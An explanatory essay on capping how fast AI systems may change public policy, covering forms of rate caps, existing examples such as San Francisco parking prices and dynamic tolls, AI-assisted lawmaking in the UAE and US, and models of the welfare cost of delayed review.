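# Limiting how fast AI systems may change public policy, and what the waiting costs

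## What would it mean to cap how fast an AI may change public policy?

A rate cap limits how often, or how far, an AI system may change public policy between human reviews. Software can draft a new version of a benefit rule or a school-admission formula in minutes, and another the next day. Citizens need longer than that to notice that a rule has changed, and legislatures and courts need longer still to decide whether it should stand. A cap slows the changes to a pace that people can follow, but it also holds back some that would have made people's lives better.

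The systems at issue are *policy optimizers*, AI systems that repeatedly propose or make changes to public policy to raise a chosen measure, such as average life satisfaction. A ministry runs one when it has a system measure a rule's effects, adjust the rule, and repeat the process. Asking a chatbot to draft one bill does not qualify, because the definition requires repetition.

Suppose a national employment service offers jobseekers regular meetings with an adviser, a training course, a subsidy to the employer who hires them, or little more than a monthly check-in. The service asks jobseekers how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Every week, its AI system can revise the rule for who gets which support, with the aim of raising the average score. One week the rule might send everyone over fifty to a training course. A few weeks later it might reserve the course for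 people who last worked in shops and give the over-fifties an adviser instead.

A rate cap restricts only changes to rules, so existing rules can still be applied without delay. If the cap allows one revision every three months, an employment service can still place a newly unemployed woman on a course the day she registers, but a new rule about who qualifies for the course has to wait.

*Human review* means an examination by people with the authority, information and time to reject or reverse a change. An official who can veto changes but has only ten minutes for each weekly revision lacks the time. A citizens' panel that receives a one-page summary lacks the information, and a university evaluator may have both but lack the authority. A cap that counts any of these as a review would not really limit how fast an AI may change policy.

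A cap tries to protect *democratic tempo*, the pace at which a public can notice a policy, argue about it, and confirm or change it through its institutions. Its drawback is the *welfare cost of waiting*, the benefit people lose when an improvement takes effect later than it could have. Suppose the employment system finds in January that single parents do much better with an adviser than with a course, but the cap keeps the new rule out until April. Single parents who use the service in the meantime get the worse support, and for some of them a later correction comes too late. The same delay would also have held back a harmful change, so the welfare cost of waiting is only part of a cap's effect.

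Nobody appears to have explicitly proposed a rate cap on AI-made policy. Such a proposal has to draw on several separate literatures: democratic theory on why legislatures should be slow, economics on the costs of delay, learning theory on how often an algorithm needs feedback, and a smaller body of work on the ethics of automated speed. Most of this work is not about AI-run policy.

### Four dimensions of algorithmic speed

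"Fast" can mean several things, and a cap limits only some of them. In *Decision Time* (2022), Daniel Susser distinguishes four dimensions of algorithmic speed: duration, timing, frequency and lived time. He was writing about automated judgments of people, such as credit scores, risk scores for criminal defendants and the removal of social media posts, but most of his scheme also applies well to changes in policy.

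*Duration* is how long a system takes to reach a judgment. Susser worries that what the system judges also takes time to unfold. A post that reads like a death threat may turn out, a few messages later, to be a joke between friends about a surprise party, but a filter that acts within a second will act before those messages arrive. The employment service has the same problem. If a training course lasts four months, a system that revises the rule in week three is judging the course by people who have not finished it. A rate cap leaves time for the results to arrive before the next change without slowing the computation, which can still take seconds.

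*Timing* is whether an intervention comes before an act, like a locked door that prevents trespass, or after it, like a fine that punishes trespass. Susser cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that near-perfect prevention can lock in the errors of a badly written rule. For policy, the choice is whether a change waits for approval or takes effect at once and is reviewed later. A cap is compatible with either arrangement, so its designers must choose between them separately.

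*Frequency* is how often judgments come, and a limit on the number of changes restricts it directly. Susser distinguishes detecting a breach from assessing a person. Checking an ankle monitor more often only makes the alarm more precise, but re-scoring a borrower after every payment changes the assessment itself. A judgment built up over years becomes a series of pass-or-fail checks, and the borrower has less time to notice a slide and correct it. Frequent policy changes could have a similar effect. For example, a jobseeker who arranges childcare around a course may find that the rule has changed twice since she applied.

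*Lived time* is how all this feels to the people affected. Susser admits that he can only speculate about it. He argues that people need time to understand a decision before they can accept or contest it. Borrowers could once expect a new credit score roughly every month, but credit bureaus now adjust scores constantly, which makes them harder to follow and challenge. Much of the case for a rate cap rests on lived time, although a cap can affect it only indirectly, by making changes rarer or smaller.

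A limit on how *far* policy may move differs from the four, which all concern time, but it can serve the same end. Jobseekers, for example, may find ten small adjustments a year easier to live with than a single revision that rewrites the whole rule.

Susser points out that institutions already have different norms of pace, and he does not hold that speed is bad. The US Constitution gives criminal defendants a right to a speedy trial, even if that means leaving some information out. By contrast, a law that passes within days tends to provoke an outcry. People may therefore welcome software that speeds up trials but not software that speeds up lawmaking.

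### How long democratic procedures take

European Union figures give a rough idea of how slow lawmaking can be. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Parliament and the Council of national ministers must agree on a text proposed by the Commission. Most laws in the Parliament's 2014–2019 term were agreed at first reading, and those took about a year and a half on average, by the Parliament's own count.

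US federal agencies make binding rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal and invites public comment. It must then consider the comments, which can number in the hundreds of thousands or even millions, and issue a final rule with a detailed legal and factual justification. Opponents can challenge the rule in court, where judges may strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Jordan Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that courts often search these justifications for errors of fact or logic. Writing and revising a complex rule can take months and sometimes years, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed sixteen rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging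 from one year to nearly fourteen.

Citizens' assemblies are quicker but still slow. In these assemblies, ordinary people chosen by lot study a question and recommend an answer. A 2020 study of deliberative processes by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, found that the average assembly met for nearly 19 days, spread over about 47 weeks.

A weekly optimizer is very fast by comparison. The employment service could revise its rule 47 times during an average citizens' assembly, about 78 times while the EU passed one law, and about 200 times during an average rulemaking in the American sample.

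These figures cover the time it takes to make a new rule, including drafting, bargaining and a good deal of waiting in queues. Reviewing one adjustment to an existing rule should take less time. But the figures leave out the time a public needs to live under a policy and form a view of it, which is as much a part of democratic tempo as the formal procedure. They show the order of magnitude, months to years, but are not enough on their own to determine how long the interval between reviews should be.

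### Two governments that want faster rules

The question has become practical because governments have begun using AI to help write laws and have given speed as a reason.

On 14 April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones. *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), by the law firm Akin, describes a system that is to combine the country's laws with court judgments and data from public services, track how laws affect society, and suggest updates. A new cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, oversees the work. The technology site The Decoder reported that the suggestions would be regular and meant to keep the law in step with economic and social change. Officials expected the legislative cycle to speed up by as much as 70%. If that means 70% less time, a ten-month process would take three months.

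In January 2026 the government presented the system at the World Economic Forum in Davos, still as a work in progress. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) outlined a "digital twin" of the country's regulation, a live model that monitors changes, simulates their effects on the economy and society, and proposes amendments. Humans remain the decision-makers "at every critical point". Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, made the same commitment in UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), saying that authority must stay "firmly human".

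It is not entirely clear how much the plan prioritizes speed. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, noted that the white paper ranks coherent and clear legislation above "faster law", but one of the firm's lawyers told businesses to expect the rules to change more often. In November 2026 Al Hammadi was still citing the target of a cycle up to 70% faster, according to *مريم الحمادي* (2026) in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. The system was still under development then. The government hoped to open it in 2027 to federal and local bodies, lawmakers and legal specialists, and specialists would review the drafts it proposed.

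*AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, on Bruce Schneier's site Schneier on Security, argues that AI is unlikely to make lawmaking much faster because drafting is rarely the bottleneck. Most of the time goes on amending, bargaining and reaching agreement, even among a small ruling elite. If that is right, the 70% figure is optimistic for as long as people keep bargaining over each law. It also suggests that plentiful drafts will put more pressure on those later stages. The UAE is also an imperfect test of how fast a democracy could change its laws, because it is a federation of monarchies and does not directly elect its legislators. Officials there may review every amendment without the public having any comparable chance to do so.

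In the United States the push came from the Department of Transportation, which writes safety rules for aircraft, pipelines and freight trains. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told more than a hundred staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that the rules did not have to be very good, only "good enough", and that "We're flooding the zone." He said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, in 30 days.

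The 30 days cover only the first part of a rulemaking. White House review, public comment, the final justification and any lawsuit come afterwards, and the plan gave the people doing that work no extra time. The department had also lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than a hundred lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. In such a case, a fast early decision can shift the burden of errors to a slow later review, so the process looks more efficient than it is. Susser calls this *displacement*. Ascher notes that there are reasonable arguments, which no court has yet tested, that an agency breaks the law if it merely proofreads what the model wrote. But checking the reasoning independently might take about as much human effort as an ordinary rulemaking.

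AI-assisted rules have been slow to appear. When ProPublica published its report, the Transportation Department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. An earlier plan by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had called for AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. But Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed that the expected surge of actions for White House review had yet to appear. Agencies were still building tools, though. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions one at the Treasury that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. The Transportation Department's official AI plans describe a more modest use, in which AI agents sort public comments by topic and sentiment, according to an August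 2026 Bloomberg report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Former officials warned in the same report that courts might overturn rules made with such help.

Both governments' systems draft and propose laws, but people still enact them. The same is true of the earlier cases that Schneier on Security collects. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a water meter ordinance that ChatGPT had written, and Ohio has used AI since 2020 to find unnecessary text in its administrative code. The Emirati design comes closest to a policy optimizer because it would measure a law's effects and use them in the next proposal, but it has no power to enact that proposal.

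So far, systems that change a policy by themselves exist only in narrow settings, where officials have fixed the measure and the permitted adjustments in advance. San Francisco's demand-based parking prices are a forerunner. The employment service goes a step further. Its rule covers one agency and a handful of support schemes, so it is far from general lawmaking, but it decides what help unemployed people get, and they have good reason to want a say in it.

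## What forms can a cap take, and where do such caps already exist?

Rate caps come in at least six forms, which can all be illustrated with one number from the employment service. Suppose the service pays a subsidy to employers who hire people who have been out of work for at least 26 weeks. Its AI system may change this threshold, and lowering it makes the subsidy available sooner. To keep the example short, the system makes one proposal a month instead of one a week. It proposes 24 weeks in January, 22 in February and 20 in March. In April it overreacts to a month of bad data and proposes 12. In May it corrects this to 14, which it continues to propose from then on. Human reviewers approved the original 26 weeks and plan to meet again in July.

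The table gives the number of weeks in force each month under each form of cap.

| Cap | Rule for the employment service | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The system changes the number as it likes | 24 | 22 | 20 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Frequency cap | At most one change per quarter | 24 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Step cap | No single change larger than two weeks | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
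| Cumulative cap | Never more than four weeks from the number last reviewed | 24 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Fixed outer range | Always between 16 and 36 weeks | 24 | 22 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Delay | Each change takes effect two months after the service announces it | 26 | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| Expiry | Changes lapse after three months unless reviewers renew them (here they do not) | 24 | 22 | 20 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

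A frequency cap keeps rules stable between changes, but it does not limit the size of each change. The January change uses up the first quarter's allowance. In April the system can mistakenly halve the wait from 24 weeks to 12, and it then cannot correct the mistake until July.

Under the step cap, the wait reaches 14 weeks in June and never falls to 12, because the system corrects its mistake before its small steps get that far. In exchange, jobseekers face a wait in April and May that is still longer than it should be. The step cap also depends on the monthly timetable. A system that could make a change every day could cut the wait from 26 weeks to 14 in six days without breaking the two-week limit.

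A cumulative cap closes that gap because it measures change from the number the reviewers last approved. However small its steps, the system has used up its four weeks by February and has to stop until July. A stricter version would add up every movement in either direction, so going down two weeks and back up two would also exhaust the allowance.

The fixed outer range stops the April change at 16 weeks. Inside the range, though, the system can change the wait by any amount and at any time, so the wait could go from 16 weeks to 36 and back within a few days. The range protects people from extreme settings but doesn't help them keep up with the changes.

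With a delay, every change takes effect at full size, but two months late. After the first two months, changes come as often as they would with no cap. The delay is meant to give people time to object. In the table nobody does, so the 12-week rule takes effect in June even though the system dropped it in May. A sensible version would let the service withdraw a change before it takes effect.

An expiry rule, which lawyers call a sunset clause, doesn't slow a change at first. But if reviewers do nothing, it restores the 26 weeks, whereas the other caps leave the system's latest permitted change in place. The rule also has to bar the system from making further changes until the reviewers have met. Otherwise the system could reinstate a lapsed change the next day.

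A rule that limits the speed of policy change has to limit how far policy can move in a given time. A cumulative cap does this if reviews come at regular intervals, and so does a step cap combined with a frequency cap. San Francisco has used the latter for years.

### San Francisco's parking prices

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) prices most of the city's parking meters by a formula. The agency wants each block fairly full but with a space or two free, so that drivers don't have to circle. The hourly price rises by $0.25 if a block's average occupancy is 80% or more, falls by $0.25 if it is below 60%, and otherwise stays the same. Prices on a block can vary by time of day and between weekdays and weekends.

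SFMTA's *Resolution No. 250603-054* (2025) sets two legal limits on this formula, a price range and a frequency cap. Prices must stay between $1 and $13 an hour, with the upper limit rising by $1 every July from 2026. The director of transportation may change the price of a given meter at a given time of day at most once every 28 days. The formula itself adds a step cap of 25 cents.

Together the limits allow about thirteen changes a year, which can move a price by up to $3.25 an hour in one direction. According to SFMTA's *Citywide Meter Rate Adjustments*, prices changed on 13 July 2026 and the next round was due on 5 October, 84 days later, which is three times the legal minimum. The rounds in October 2025 and January 2026 were also 84 days apart. A block that costs $3 an hour and should cost $5 needs eight increases, which would take about seven months at the legal maximum speed and nearly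 two years at SFMTA's actual speed.

The step cap is now weaker in law than in practice. In the older version of the code, SFMTA tied price changes to the formula's criteria. Since spring 2025, the code has provided only that the director "may use" the formula. On a plain reading, the director could now change a price by any amount within the legal range once every 28 days. SFMTA still describes 25-cent steps in its public notices, but they now seem to be more a habit than a legal duty.

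The amendment that loosened the wording also changed prices outside the formula. In SFMTA's *Resolution No. 250415-034* (2025), the agency's board raised all meter prices by 25 cents at once and doubled the minimum from $0.50 to $1. The staff report behind it, SFMTA (2025), explained that the formula had not accounted for inflation. Costs and prices had risen by around 30% since the last across-the-board increase in February 2016, while parking rates had barely changed, averaging $2.45 an hour. The formula was working as intended, but it was designed to fill parking spaces at the right rate, and the board also needed money. So the cap restrains the official who runs the formula, but the board that wrote the formula can still make a large change when it wants to. Here the board gave published notice and held a public hearing first, and the new rules took effect 31 days after enactment, a delay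 of the kind in the table.

San Francisco also uses expiry. SFMTA's *Resolution No. 260421-031* (2026) lets the director try experimental parking rates for up to six months. It also covers special meter prices near stadiums and concert halls, which may change in steps of 50 cents, again no more than once every 28 days. A cumulative cap is the only form missing from the city's parking law, so many 25-cent steps in the same direction can add up before a person looks at the total.

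The 28-day limit applies to each meter and time of day separately, so it doesn't limit how many prices change at once. *Is the Curb 80% Full or 20% Empty?* (Millard-Ball, Weinberger and Hampshire, 2014) reports that each round during the pilot could bring more than 1,500 price adjustments on 256 blocks. A driver who always parks on the same street can easily keep up with one change every few weeks, but an official would find it much harder to examine every change in a round.

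### Did the small steps work?

The pilot, called SFpark, began in 2011 in seven areas with about 7,000 metered spaces. It let prices change faster than today's rule does. SFMTA's *Overview Presentation* describes changes every six to eight weeks, with a cut of 50 cents on blocks less than 30% full, so prices could fall twice as fast as they could rise. The price on a block that stayed nearly empty could have dropped from $3 to $1 an hour in four rounds, or roughly half a year. Under the present rule and timetable, the same drop would take eight rounds and almost two years. The legal price range was narrower in the pilot, from $0.25 to $6 an hour.

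SFpark produced an unusual amount of data on the effects of small, regular policy changes. Pierce and Shoup's *Getting the Prices Right* (2013) examined 5,294 price changes from the first year, comparing each block's average occupancy in the six weeks before a change with its average in the six weeks after. It then calculated the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in occupancy divided by the percentage change in price. The average was -0.4, so a 10% price rise went with a 4% fall in occupancy. Individual results varied widely. On one block near City Hall, occupancy rose from 33% to 47% after one price cut and then fell to 20% after another.

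They also suspected that the steps were too small in some places. On Drumm Street, downtown, the price rose from $3.50 to $4.50 in six months and occupancy fell from 98% to 86%, still above the target. On Beach Street, at Fisherman's Wharf, the price fell from $3 to $1.75 and occupancy rose from 27% to 56%, still below the target.

The -0.4 didn't hold up well. In a reply, *Evaluating the Impacts of Performance-Based Parking*, Millard-Ball, Weinberger and Hampshire (2014) pointed out that prices affect occupancy, but under the formula occupancy also affects prices. A block that is usually 75% full will reach 82% in some periods by chance, and the formula will raise the price. In the next period occupancy will probably fall back towards 75%. This reversion to the mean would probably have happened at the old price too, but it will look like a response to the increase.

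They simulated a city in which price has no effect on occupancy, to see how much of Pierce and Shoup's result would still appear. They gave each block its real average occupancy, let occupancy vary at random by about as much as it did in the data, and applied San Francisco's formula. Over 10,000 simulations, the average elasticity was -0.56, larger in magnitude than the one Pierce and Shoup had measured.

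They then looked for real effects by comparing blocks just on either side of a threshold. A block that is 79% full keeps its price and one that is 80% full gets an increase, though the two are otherwise much alike. If single price changes affected what drivers did, occupancy should have changed differently on the two sides, but in more than two years of data it did not. This is a convincing objection to the -0.4, but only for the short run. Drivers might ignore any one 25-cent change and still respond once several have added up. The reply's advice to planners was to make changes big enough to notice at once or to be patient.

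The gradual price changes seem to have helped somewhat. Millard-Ball and colleagues evaluated the whole programme over two years and ten rounds of changes, comparing the pilot blocks with 55 control blocks where prices stayed at $2 an hour. Each round brought occupancy about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points closer to the target range, for a total of one or two points. They also estimated that drivers cruised about 50% less in search of a space than they would have without the programme. This estimate is less certain, because it rests on simulated searches and the effect was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. The reduction is also small in absolute terms. In the simulations, the average driver in the pilot areas passed only 0.13 of a block before finding a space, although the city's own surveyors, who followed fixed routes, recorded 0.75.

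Parking did not become easier to find in the pilot areas, by this account, but it got worse faster in the control areas as the local economy recovered and more people drove. SFMTA's *SFpark Pilot Project Evaluation* (2014) reported more favorable results. Pilot blocks met the occupancy target 31% more often than before and were too full 16% less often, while control blocks met the target 6% more often and were too full 51% more often. The average price fell from $2.69 to $2.58. The two evaluations may differ partly because the academics gave more weight to blocks where more drivers arrived, and the agency looked only at weekday daytime hours. Both found that the pilot areas did better than the control areas. But the pilot also introduced new ways to pay, longer time limits and live information about free spaces, and neither evaluation separates the effects of these changes from the effects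 of the prices.

Neither evaluation compared the formula with a faster one, so the San Francisco data cannot show how much was lost because of the cap. They do suggest that if a tight cap makes each step too small to have a measurable effect, any policy optimizer working under it cannot learn much from one step before it takes the next.

### Tolls that change every few minutes

By contrast, some road tolls change many times an hour without a human looking at each change. In Minnesota's express lanes, the fee for people driving alone can change every three minutes, according to MnDOT, the state's transport department. It rises and falls with traffic to keep the lane moving at 50 to 55 miles an hour. The fee can change as many times in one hour as San Francisco's law allows a parking price to change in a year and a half. The frequency of changes is practically uncapped, but the fee must stay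 between $0.25 and $8.

Washington State has a similar arrangement on Interstate 405, near Seattle. A computer updates the tolls every few minutes, according to WSDOT's *I-405 Express Toll Lanes*. The Washington Administrative Code, in *What are the toll rates for the I-405 express toll lanes?*, set the range in 2024 at $1 to $15 and required average speeds above 45 miles an hour at least 90% of the time in peak hours. The state's transportation commissioners review the range and the results, and leave each toll to the algorithm. State law requires the commission to check periodically whether the tolls are keeping traffic moving, and the Washington State Transportation Commission's *2025 I-405-SR 167 Toll Rate Setting* describes one such review, in which the commissioners considered new rates and policies.

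A system doesn't even need a fixed range. Planetizen's *As Tolls Increase, Vehicle Trips Decrease on Dynamically Priced Express Lanes* (2020) described a stretch of Interstate 66 in Virginia, just outside Washington, DC, where tolls changed every six minutes and had no upper limit. The operator had to keep traffic moving at 45 miles an hour or more, and could raise the toll as high as necessary to do so.

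People can put up with this partly because a toll requires little of them. In Washington State the toll lanes run beside free ones, according to the Washington State Transportation Commission's *I-405 & SR 167 Express Toll Lanes Rates & Policies*, so a driver who dislikes the price can stay out. She doesn't need to know what the toll was ten minutes ago or will be tomorrow, whereas a jobseeker who plans the next six months around a subsidy rule needs to know whether it will change.

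One could also argue that a new toll is not a change of policy, because the policy is the formula, the range and the speed target, and the toll at 8:06 only applies them. The same argument would cover San Francisco's meters, where it does little harm because the formula is so simple that anyone can work out the next price from the last occupancy figure. It would do much more harm at the employment service. If the official rule were just "give each jobseeker whatever raises life satisfaction most", every weekly revision would count as applying the rule, and a cap on rule changes would never restrict anything. A cap therefore has to treat the number of weeks, and whatever else people plan around, as part of the rule.

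### Medical devices, high-risk AI and federal regulations

Some laws already deal with AI systems that change after approval. In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a device. For software that learns from new data, that could mean a new application after every retraining. Since December 2022, a federal statute has allowed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. In its application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025.

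An authorised plan works like a fixed outer range. If it covers retraining a scan-reading program on new images, the statute sets no minimum time between retrainings, although the tests in the plan will take some time. A change outside the plan needs a new application, however slowly the maker introduces it.

The European Union's AI Act takes much the same approach to what it calls high-risk systems. These include AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, so the employment service's system might well be one. The provider of a high-risk system must assess it against the Act's requirements before putting it into use, and again after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider set in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. These rules, too, limit the range of changes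 but not their speed. The Act originally scheduled most of its high-risk duties for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this type.

Neither law would limit how fast an AI system could change policy, because both regulate changes to a product. The employment service's system could rewrite the subsidy rule every week while its own software stayed the same, and the provision on modifications would not apply.

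American law already delays some policy changes. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must generally publish a new binding rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Congressional Review Act extends this to 60 days for major rules, mainly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, to give Congress time to vote them down. Agencies can skip either wait if they show good cause, such as an emergency, and the 30-day wait does not apply to rules that relieve a restriction.

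These are delays as the table defines them, and they add to the months or years that notice and comment already takes. On their own, they would not slow a policy optimizer for long. If an agency finished a new rule every day, it would wait 30 days for the first one to take effect, and after that a rule would take effect daily.

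## How much welfare is lost while a better policy waits?

The welfare lost under a cap depends on which change it delays. In the simplest case, everyone already knows the change is good, and the loss is the gain per person times the number of people times the length of the delay. Suppose the employment service finds a better way to assign advisers, which would raise the life satisfaction of 2 million jobseekers by 0.05 points on the 0-to-10 scale. If a cap delays it by half a year, they lose 0.05 × 2,000,000 × 0.5 = 50,000 point-years, where a point-year is one extra point for one person for one year.

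The British government calls a point-year a WELLBY and has an official price for it. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* puts the price at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the manual officials use to weigh the costs and benefits of public projects, still refers them to that guidance for the figure. At £13,000 per point-year, the half-year delay costs £650 million, or £25 million a week. Across the guidance's range, the total cost runs from £500 million to £800 million.

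The delay deprives each person of only 0.05 points of life satisfaction, but the total loss equals that of keeping about 109,000 people out of work for a year, leaving aside their lost wages. This comparison uses the Treasury guidance's figure of 0.46 points for the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction, and it assumes that small gains add up. The Treasury's method counts a step from 3 to 4 the same as a step from 7 to 8, and one person's point the same as another's, so anyone who thinks that people can't feel a change of 0.05 will reject the sum. The comparison also depends on the 0.05 being right. The Treasury asks for high confidence about cause and effect, preferably from a randomized trial, and that would seldom be possible for a system that revises its rules every week.

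If improvements turn up at random times, a frequency cap delays them by half its interval on average, so a yearly cap causes an average delay of six months. A quarterly cap would delay the same improvement by six or seven weeks, costing jobseekers about £160 million. If the system finds ten such improvements in a year, jobseekers lose ten times as much, so a cap costs more when the system finds more improvements.

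### When some of the proposals are bad

Usually nobody knows beforehand which changes are improvements. Suppose a share *p* of the system's proposals are good and bring a benefit of *b* a week. The rest are harmful and do *h* of harm a week for *L* weeks, until someone notices and reverses them. A review takes *D* weeks, catches a share *q* of the harmful proposals and, for simplicity, never rejects a good one.

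Without a review, everything takes effect at once. With one, the good proposals arrive *D* weeks late, which costs *pbD* per proposal on average. In return the reviewers stop some of the harmful ones, which saves (1 − *p*)*qhL*. The review pays for itself if the saving is larger than the cost, that is, if

*D* < (1 − *p*)*qhL* / (*pb*)

Suppose 80% of proposals are good, reviewers catch half of the bad ones, a bad change lasts 40 weeks, and a good change helps as much each week as a bad one harms. The break-even delay is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 / 0.8 = 5 weeks, so a one-month review is worth having, but a two-month review does more harm than good. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the table shows how it changes when each one is varied separately.

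| Change to the example | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 5 weeks |
| Half of the proposals are good | 20 weeks |
| 95% of the proposals are good | About 1 week |
| Reviewers catch a quarter of the bad ones | 2.5 weeks |
| Someone notices a bad change after 4 weeks | Half a week |
| A bad change does ten times as much harm a week | 50 weeks |
| The harm lasts ten years | 65 weeks |

Delay alone prevents no harm here, because a harmful change that gets past the reviewers still does its 40 weeks of damage, only later. If the reviewers catch nothing (*q* = 0), the break-even delay is zero. A mandatory 30-day wait therefore helps only if somebody uses the 30 days to find the bad rules and stop them.

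As the system improves, the case for review gets weaker, unless its remaining mistakes are serious. A system that is right 95% of the time justifies only about a week of review if its mistakes are as mild as in the example. If they do ten times as much harm per week as a good change does good, the break-even delay rises to between ten and eleven weeks. Better monitoring can partly replace review, because it shortens *L*. But monitoring can't help much where the damage is permanent, as when a jobseeker loses her flat because of a bad rule and doesn't get it back when the service corrects the rule.

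*D* has to include the time proposals spend waiting for review. If reviewers meet at fixed intervals and decide on the day, proposals wait half an interval on average, so with a break-even delay of five weeks, reviewers can meet every ten weeks. If they also need two weeks to examine each proposal, they have to meet every six weeks.

### When the best policy keeps moving

So far we have assumed that the better policy stays the same during the wait, but the best settings for many policies change. For example, the right threshold for the hiring subsidy depends on how many jobs there are, which varies constantly.

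Suppose the best setting follows a *random walk*. Each week it moves by a random amount that is independent of its earlier moves, with an average of zero and a variance of *σ*². Reviewers set the rule exactly right every *T* weeks, and the cap forbids any change in between. Because the variances of independent moves add up, the expected squared distance between the rule and the best setting is *σ*²*t* at *t* weeks after a review. Assume the weekly loss is (*c*/2) times the squared distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

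The expected weekly loss after *t* weeks is then (*c*/2)*σ*²*t*. It rises in a straight line from zero just after one review to (*c*/2)*σ*²*T* just before the next, and its average is half of that, *cσ*²*T*/4. If each review costs *K*, reviews cost *K*/*T* per week. The total is

weekly cost = *cσ*²*T*/4 + *K*/*T*

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, which is where *cσ*²/4 = *K*/*T*². Solving for *T* gives the best interval:

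*T*\* = 2√(*K*/(*cσ*²))

If a review costs £1,000,000 and *cσ*² is £40,000 per week squared, each week without a review adds £20,000 to the expected weekly loss, and the best interval between reviews is 2 × √25 = 10 weeks. The average weekly cost is then £200,000, of which £100,000 comes from the outdated rule and £100,000 from the reviews. With yearly reviews, the total is about £539,000 a week, nearly all of it from outdated rules. With weekly reviews, it is £1,010,000 a week, about twice as much as with yearly reviews, and nearly all of it is the cost of reviewing.

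A rough guess at the best interval between reviews is good enough. Reviewing every 5 weeks or every 20 weeks costs £250,000 a week, only a quarter more than the minimum, and reviewing quarterly costs £207,000 a week. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the cost of a review, so if a review cost a quarter as much, the interval would fall by only half, from ten weeks to five.

### Small steps towards a large change

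A policy change under a step cap can start at once but takes longer to finish. San Francisco's parking formula, for example, takes eight quarterly steps, or about two years, to raise a price by $2.

If losses again grow with the square of the distance, a step cap that takes two years to let a change through loses much less welfare than a two-year delay, because the early steps remove most of the weekly loss. A gap of $2 does 64 times as much damage per week as a gap of 25 cents. The first step removes nearly a quarter of the weekly loss, and the first four remove three quarters. If the first step comes immediately, the whole climb loses about as much welfare as leaving the price alone for six and a half months and then raising it by $2 all at once.

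This is true only if the best price stays fixed or moves back and forth. Suppose it rises steadily by $1.50 a year while the cap allows $1 a year. Even if the price starts exactly right, it is 50 cents too low after one year, $2 too low after four and $5 too low after ten. By then the weekly loss is a hundred times what it was after the first year. In general, if the best setting moves by *v* a year and the cap allows *s*, the gap after *t* years is (*v* − *s*)*t* whenever *v* is larger than *s*, and it keeps growing until the drift slows or someone loosens the cap.

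### What slow electricity prices cost

Economists have done something close to the third calculation for the electricity market. The cost of producing power changes hourly, sometimes by a factor of a hundred within a day, but most American customers pay the same price at all hours. On hot afternoons they use power that costs more to produce than they pay, and at night they forgo power that would have cost almost nothing to produce. Economists call this wasted value *deadweight loss*. In theory, a price that matched the cost every hour would eliminate it.

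Hinchberger, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficiency of Dynamic Electricity Prices*, used data from all seven US wholesale markets to estimate how much of the loss would remain under less responsive prices. The table gives yearly averages for 2014 to 2020. "Old data" means prices from the three preceding years, and the last column is calculated from the dollar figures.

| How the utility sets its prices | Yearly loss ($ million) | Share of the loss removed |
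|---|---|---|
| One flat price, from old data | 2,196 | – |
| Two rates, peak and off-peak, from old data | 1,998 | 9% |
| 48 rates, by month, weekend and time of day, from old data | 1,991 | 9% |
| Two rates from old data, with the right average for the year | 1,497 | 32% |
| 48 rates from old data, with the right average for the year | 1,491 | 32% |
| 48 rates, from the year's own data | 1,111 | 49% |

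Going from one rate to two saves $198 million a year, and going from two to 48 saves another $7 million, because the finer pattern in the old data mostly doesn't repeat. Getting the year's average right saves about $500 million. No utility could do this fully, since it would have to know the average in advance, but the figure shows how much of the loss comes from outdated prices. If this carries over to AI-run policy, a policy optimizer would do better to update a simple rule often than to write a very detailed rule and leave it in force for years.

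Updating a simple price more frequently seems to help. Holland and Mansur, in *The Distributional and Environmental Effects of Time-Varying Prices in Competitive Electricity Markets*, simulated the market for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. In their simulation, resetting a flat price every month instead of every year reduced the deadweight loss by about 30%, more than charging different rates at different times of day did.

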